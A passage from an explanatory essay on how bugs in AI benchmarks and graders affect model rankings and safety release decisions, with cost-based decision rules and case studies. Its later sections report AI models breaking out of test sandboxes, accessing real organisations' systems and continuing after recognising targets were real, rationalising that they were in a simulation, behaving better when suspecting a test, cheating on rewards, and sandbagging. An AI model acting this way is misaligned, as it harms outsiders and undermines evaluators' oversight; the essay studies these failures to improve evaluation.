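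The uneven simulation, like the even one, treats errors as independent, but errors caused by a bug rarely are. The even simulation above changes about seven failures per repetition, scattered over both models, so most of the effect on the gap cancels out. If a single behavior of A's caused all seven, A's true score would be 67 and B would be behind. Seven random changes would all land on A in only about one repetition in a hundred.

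Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulations that altered the judge model's labels in *XL-SafetyBench*, a test of how models handle harmful and culturally sensitive requests in ten countries. They found that the rankings were stable, but caution that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. To imitate a systematic fault, an evaluator has to change grades in groups, such as all of one model's failures on tasks that share a checker or file format. The evaluator can then list the groups whose changed grades would overturn the conclusion, and inspect those by hand.

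### Searching only when a result looks wrong

People look for bugs when a result surprises them and stop when it looks right. Dubois and colleagues began their search for refusals because the model's score was "unexpectedly low". That is a good reason to look, but scores that are unexpectedly high, or that match expectations by accident, often go unchecked.

Suppose a benchmark has ten faults. Five each turn one of A's passes into a failure, and the other five do the same to B. A team that expects A to win reads A's failures while A is behind, repairs the five faults in A's results and stops. Each repair is justified, but together they give A an unearned gain of five passes over B.

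Shahidi and colleagues found that a benchmark can rank models in the expected order even when its grader is broken. Their system builds benchmarks automatically and accepts one only if it meets several conditions, including that models known to be stronger score higher. To test these conditions, they broke the grader on purpose. One broken version read only the agent's own account of its work, not the code, and still put all five pairs of models in the expected order. The system rejected it only because the pass rates, at 90% to 96%, were above the permitted range.

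They acknowledge that an accepted benchmark could reflect quirks of the models used to build it, and they took some precautions. They don't let the system change the grader to produce the intended ranking. They also tested finished benchmarks on models that weren't used to build them, after writing down which model they expected to win. As predicted, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4, scoring 65.8% to 60.5%.

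A team running an ordinary evaluation can apply the same principle by deciding, before anyone sees the scores, which crashes and faulty tasks to exclude. The team also decides in advance how many attempts to read, then reads them all even if the ranking starts to look right halfway through. Dubois and colleagues advise keeping human raters unaware of the result the researchers expect. Hiding the model's name and the recorded grade helps, although an agent's style can still reveal the model.

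The sample should include passes as well as failures. Engineers who reviewed 58 verdicts for Shahidi and colleagues judged five wrong. All five were false failures, which is informative only because the engineers had also reviewed passes.

Each fix then has to be applied to every model. The CORE-Bench leaderboard doesn't meet this standard because it has only one manually checked entry. If applying a repair to every model is impractical, a corrected score can still be useful as an absolute score, but it shouldn't be ranked beside uncorrected ones.

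### What to publish with a correction

If a team publishes only a corrected score, readers have to trust the correction. Masters and colleagues propose also publishing a "rollout card" with the record of each attempt, the rules used to score those records and a list of what each score left out. Readers can then apply a different rule. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the same submissions score 34.2% if beating the median competitor counts as a pass and 13.3% if only a gold medal does. On τ-bench, switching between graders changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team that publishes a rollout card can still choose the rule that favors its model, but others can see which rule it chose.

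Liu recommends some smaller additions. Each score should come with the versions of the grading code and tasks that produced it, and the share of attempts that reached the grader. Each recorded action should have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took it. A re-grading tool should stop with an error when too many replayed calls return something different from the original, so that it doesn't print a score 82 points too low without warning. When a change is too large for a before-and-after table to make old and new results comparable, maintainers can put the results on separate pages, as τ²-bench's maintainers did with version 2.0.0.

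For the invented example, the correction would list the 15 rerun tasks, the six re-graded tasks, and the old and new versions of the containers and the grader. It would give the number of attempts that crashed or never reached the grader, separately for A and B. It would also include all three rows of the table, because a reader may accept one repair and dispute the other.

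## Deciding whether a bug changes a safety or deployment decision

A developer often has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has finished investigating a bug. It can treat the model as dangerous or as safe, and either choice may be wrong. The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Restricting a harmless model loses sales and frustrates customers, while releasing a dangerous one can hurt people who have never used it. Whether a bug matters to the decision therefore depends on the harm from each mistake as well as on the score.

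### How scores enter a release decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Every covered model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI gives these tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. Otherwise it can recommend safeguards, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or a test by outside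 experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Google follows a similar process under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds that are designed to be crossed before a model reaches a critical capability level. If a model crosses one, Google assesses it more closely, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response plan. If a model reaches none of the critical capability levels, Google considers it acceptable to develop further and release. For a new version of a model it has already assessed, a lighter set of tests, including automated benchmarks, may be enough to confirm that the model is still below those levels.

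At both companies, then, a high score starts an investigation, while a low score can end one. Experts have a good chance of catching a false pass when they examine the model again, but a false failure can easily go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to check a reassuring score.

Anthropic does not set scores that decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show this. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, and sets out its own reasoning every three to six months in Risk Reports, which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy as current in December. The May 2025 version was closer to a rule about margins, because it let the company release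 a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

When a decision rests on an argument, a bug weakens one step of it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A bug that hid such capabilities would undermine this claim, but it wouldn't affect the separate claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Safety decisions can also depend on trends. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research, so errors as large as those in time horizons could affect these decisions.

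All three companies weigh other evidence besides scores. Google looks at outside evaluations and at what happens after release. To judge whether its models can speed up AI research, it also uses its own experience of working with them. OpenAI's advisory group considers how sound the test methods were, so its review is the natural place to raise a known bug. The company also treats a measured ability as a lower bound, since people may later get more out of the same model. It therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds. These precautions help when a model refuses or underperforms on a task it could do, but they don't correct for a grader that rejects correct work.

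OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

### A rule for choosing between two mistakes

Let q be the probability that a model is over the threshold, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a needless restriction. Clearing the model costs M with probability q, so its expected cost is qM. Restricting the model is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − q)F. Restricting is the better choice when:

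q > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being dangerous. This means restricting many models that are probably safe.

Suppose a developer treats 50% on a hacking test as the threshold, and a model scores 44% with a standard error of 3 points. Calculating the probability that the model's true score exceeds the threshold requires a prior, meaning a belief about the true score before the test. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all true scores as equally likely. The threshold is two standard errors above the observed score, so under a flat prior the probability is 2.3%. That is below 4.8%, so the developer clears the model.

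Suppose someone then discovers that a program was missing from the containers, and that the resulting false failures lowered the model's score by 2 points. The corrected score is 46%, only 1.33 standard errors below the threshold, and the probability rises to 9%. The developer should restrict the model, even though its corrected score is still below the threshold.

The same bug would be irrelevant if the observed score were 30%. The corrected score would be 32%, six standard errors below the threshold, which gives a probability of about one in a billion. The normal curve is unreliable that far out, so the exact figure should not be taken literally, but no reasonable adjustment would bring it near 4.8%.

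The probability reaches 4.8% at a score of 45%, so the decision changes at that score. The model that scored 44% was therefore ruled out by a margin of only one point, rather than the six it appeared to have. On a 100-task test, a bug that caused two false failures could have changed the decision.

### When people disagree about the costs

Nobody knows the exact cost of missing a dangerous model. The calculation is still useful, because it shows how much of the disagreement matters.

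| M compared with F | Cut-off | Highest score that clears the model | Before correction (44%) | After correction (46%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% | 47.1% | Clear | Clear |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 45.0% | Clear | Restrict |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 43.0% | Restrict | Restrict |

The bug changes the decision only if a missed danger (M) is between about 10 and 43 times as bad as a needless restriction (F). Someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad would restrict the model with or without the bug, and someone who thinks it is five times as bad would clear the model either way.

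The decision also depends on the prior. Suppose independent evidence had suggested a true score of about 30%, give or take 10 points. Combining that estimate with the corrected score of 46% gives a probability of 3.2%, and the developer would clear the model after all. But if the 30% is a similar model's score from the same faulty containers, it isn't independent evidence and is probably too low for the same reason.

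A correction is also uncertain. If the estimated loss of 2 points has a standard error of 1.5 points, the probability under the flat prior rises from 9% to 12%. Knowing that a bug exists, but not its exact size, can therefore be enough to undo a rule-out.

A developer could handle an unrepaired bug cautiously by counting every affected failure as a pass. If the model's score is still below the point at which the decision changes, the developer can clear the model without a rerun. There is a precedent in OpenAI's framework for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on safety tests. If OpenAI can't find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, the framework suggests using a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored.

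Fixing a bug makes a test score more accurate, but it doesn't make the test a better proxy for danger. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies, and if a test is badly chosen, a model could be dangerous at a score of 40% or harmless at 60%.

### Smaller precautions have lower cut-offs

Developers can take precautions other than holding a model back, and each precaution has its own cut-off. Suppose extra monitoring costs a tenth as much as the full restriction and would prevent half of the harm. If M is 20 times F, monitoring costs 0.1F and would prevent 10F of harm, so its cut-off is 1%. The probability was already 2.3% before anyone found the bug, so the developer should have added monitoring then, and the correction affects only the decision about the full restriction.

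The cut-off can also be higher. Withdrawing a released model may disrupt customers far more than delaying its release would have. If the harm from withdrawal is 3F, the cut-off is 13%, so a probability of 9% wouldn't justify withdrawal. The same bug, with the same corrected score, can therefore lead to a different decision if it is found a month after release rather than a month before.

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model before it was sure how capable the model was in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that preliminary tests and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and monitored every agentic use of the model for risky actions. Axios reports in *OpenAI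 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The company planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026).

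If the August result had been a false alarm, perhaps because of false passes, it would have led to 25 days of slower work and some extra monitoring. Constantin puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also warned users that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate work. If false failures had hidden the ability instead, OpenAI might have kept Astra at the High level, where it had placed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and added the extra controls later or not at all. OpenAI changed what it did within a day of failing to rule out the ability, though the case can't show whether it balanced these risks correctly.

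Anthropic took a smaller precaution with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, it judged that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a case about misalignment risks only for models above the threshold.

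In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its earlier safety tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several attempts. Both omissions can make a model look weaker than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error when a test is meant to rule out a harmful ability. Anthropic decided the omissions were immaterial because it believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it began tracking such gaps. That reasoning is sound if the model scored far below the level that would cause concern, but the announcement doesn't give the margins, so outsiders can't check.

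### When a rerun is worth the delay

Rerunning the benchmark is useful only if the new result could change the decision. At an observed score of 30%, no plausible result would, so a rerun would not be useful for this purpose even if it were free.

The value can be large near the cut-off. If the developer of the model that scored 44% thinks the bug is equally likely to have lowered its score by 2 points or not at all, the probability that the model is over the threshold is halfway between 2.3% and 9.1%, or 5.7%. Without more information, the developer should restrict the model, at an expected loss of 0.94F.

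A paired rerun could reveal which case is true:

| What the rerun finds | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The bug cost nothing | Clear the model | 0.46F |
| The bug cost 2 points | Restrict the model | 0.91F |
| Average, if both are equally likely | | 0.68F |

The rerun lowers the expected cost from 0.94F to 0.68F, so it is worth up to 0.26F. If a needless restriction would cost $10 million, the developer should be willing to pay up to $2.6 million for the rerun, including the cost of the delay. A real rerun is worth somewhat less because its results are imperfect.

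The loss from the delay may well exceed the cost of the computing. If restricting a harmless model for a year causes a loss of F, and the loss builds up evenly, holding the model back for a one-week rerun loses about 0.02F, less than a tenth of what the rerun is worth. Releasing the model during that week would avoid this loss but expose the public to whatever the model can do. Some releases are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

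If correcting a bug leaves a developer unable to rule out a capability, running more attempts can sometimes make it possible again. Suppose a larger set of clean runs also averages 46%, but with a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 3. The probability falls from 9% to 0.4%, and the developer can clear the model. This works only if most of the original uncertainty came from variation between runs, not from the choice of tasks.

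### Why the direction of an error matters

If a test of a dangerous ability scores successful attempts as failures, the model looks less capable than it is, which threatens any conclusion that it lacks the ability. Bugs that score failed attempts as successes make the model look more capable and can cause needless restrictions, but they can't undermine that conclusion by themselves, because correcting them would lower the score further.

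In a test of misconduct, a pass usually means that the model behaved properly, and the roles reverse.

| Kind of test | False failures | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | A dangerous model may look safe | A harmless model may look dangerous |
| Misconduct | Proper behaviour may look like misconduct | Misconduct may go unrecorded |

When checking a test of honesty, a safety team should read a sample of the attempts that the grader marked as clean. A team that learned from capability tests to worry mostly about false failures would check the wrong attempts.

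Crashed runs can make a model look safer in both capability and misconduct tests. If a container crashes during a hacking task, the pipeline may record that the model couldn't break in. In a misconduct test, the pipeline may record no misconduct even though the run ended before the model had a chance to misbehave. If a developer runs both tests on the same unreliable servers, one fault could make both results look reassuring. Reporting the share of runs that reached the grader would expose the problem in either test.

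An error that makes a model look safer than it is can also affect decisions about later models. When a model sets off one of Google's alerts but is then judged to be far from the critical level, Google may adjust the alert threshold. If the model only seemed far from that level because of false failures in the follow-up tests, the new threshold could be too high for the next model.

### Which sandbox comparison a small bug could overturn

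Three results from November 2026 show how the size of the gap between models affects whether a bug changes a decision. For these tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the barrier that keeps an agent inside its test environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

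The order of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily depend on a bug. If the grader missed one in 16 of Mythos 5.2's violations and none of Opus 5.5's, the models' true violation rates would be the same. Chance could also explain the gap. With 1,000 scenarios, for example, a 0.2-point gap would be two scenarios, while the standard error of each rate would be about half a point.

For a grader bug to explain the whole gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5, the grader would have to miss 92% of Mythos 5.2's violations while catching all of Mythos 5's. Anyone who reads a few dozen of the attempts marked as clean should notice a bug that large.

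So a small bug could not close the 36-point gap, but the gap may still exaggerate how much safer Mythos 5.2 is in practice. The model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the grader's score is still correct, and fixing the code won't show how the model behaves outside tests.

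### Six runs among 141,006

A bug can also require a decision even if it doesn't affect any score. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have gained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

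In the tests, Claude had to find information hidden in an invented company's network. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. But the internet connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment Anthropic was using.

Even if the grader had scored all six runs wrongly, the average across the 141,006 runs would have moved by just 0.004 percentage points. Yet in one incident, Claude obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, the effects reached 15 real systems, including one at a security company that had no connection to the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

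Running the test caused the harm, so comparing scores would never have revealed it. An evaluator deciding whether to continue after such a fault has to include harm to outsiders in M. Pausing tests for a few days does little harm by comparison, so the cut-off is very low. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of internet access, one day before it identified the three incidents.

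Anthropic had designed the tests to measure hacking skill, but because of the fault, the six runs instead showed how models behave when their instructions are false and their targets are real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

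Anthropic warns against reading much into the fact that the research model was the newest of the three. The models faced different scenarios, and two of them account for only one run each, so the comparison is weak evidence that newer models behave better. A fair comparison would put every model through the same simulated scenario many times.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the scaffold and its operation than to misalignment. A month later, after learning more, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also identified two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It still believed that the faulty setup had contributed. The six runs don't belong in a score for hacking skill, but an evaluator who threw them out entirely would have lost evidence that belongs in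 an assessment of conduct.

Irregular's tests of other models had the same fault. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test because the invented target happened to share its name with a real domain. Anthropic described the same kind of coincidence in the Opus 4.7 runs.

OpenAI also described an incident at AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Open access let models act on real systems in both AISI's and Irregular's tests, but it was a design choice at AISI and a bug at Irregular. Irregular therefore had to close a connection, while AISI had to reconsider its rules. AISI's prompt had specified which networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet.

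Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to monitor runs as they happen. It also recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and makes the claim about access false. Evaluators should also check that each task is solvable, since impossible tasks encourage models to look for workarounds.

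Environment bugs can do lasting damage when developers also train models in the faulty environments. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It later trained an experimental model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the faulty environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do in an ordinary training run. But unlike the error in a benchmark score, that harm isn't limited by the number of affected tasks.

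### Whether several tests protect a decision

OpenAI's advisory group judges a model on all the available evidence, and Anthropic and Google don't rely on a single benchmark either, so a small bug in one test often won't change a release decision. If a model scores far below the threshold on five sound tests and slightly below it on a faulty sixth, correcting the sixth is unlikely to change the decision.

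The protection from using several tests depends on the tests failing for different reasons. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will wrongly clear it once in 100,000 cases. If there is also a 2% chance that one fault makes all five wrong together, the probability rises to just over 2%, about 2,000 times as high. Adding a sixth test exposed to the same fault would hardly lower it.

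Tests can share a fault because they run in the same containers or use a scaffold that cuts off long outputs. If a model refuses dangerous requests, every test of it can also understate its ability. An outside evaluator helps only if its setup is separate. Anthropic and OpenAI each received results from Irregular, so someone who treated the two sets as independent checks on the field would have counted the same misconfiguration twice.

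Several tests can also lose their value together as models improve. This can happen when broken tasks keep the highest score a model can legitimately get below a test's warning line. If a dangerous-capability test had as large a share of broken tasks as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified, even an extremely capable model would score below a warning line of 85% unless it passed some of the broken tasks by cheating or from memory.

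Even tests without serious bugs eventually become too easy. If a model solves nearly every task in all of them, a developer who still wants to argue that it is below a higher capability threshold must rely more on judgement.

After auditing the coding benchmarks, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe. A developer can reduce that risk by including some evidence from outside the shared pipeline. For example, experts can work with the model directly, or staff can record how much it speeds up their research. This evidence is less precise than a benchmark score and easier to skew towards a preferred answer. But a missing program in a test container can't affect it, so it is a more useful check on a borderline decision to rule out a capability than another automated test on the same servers.
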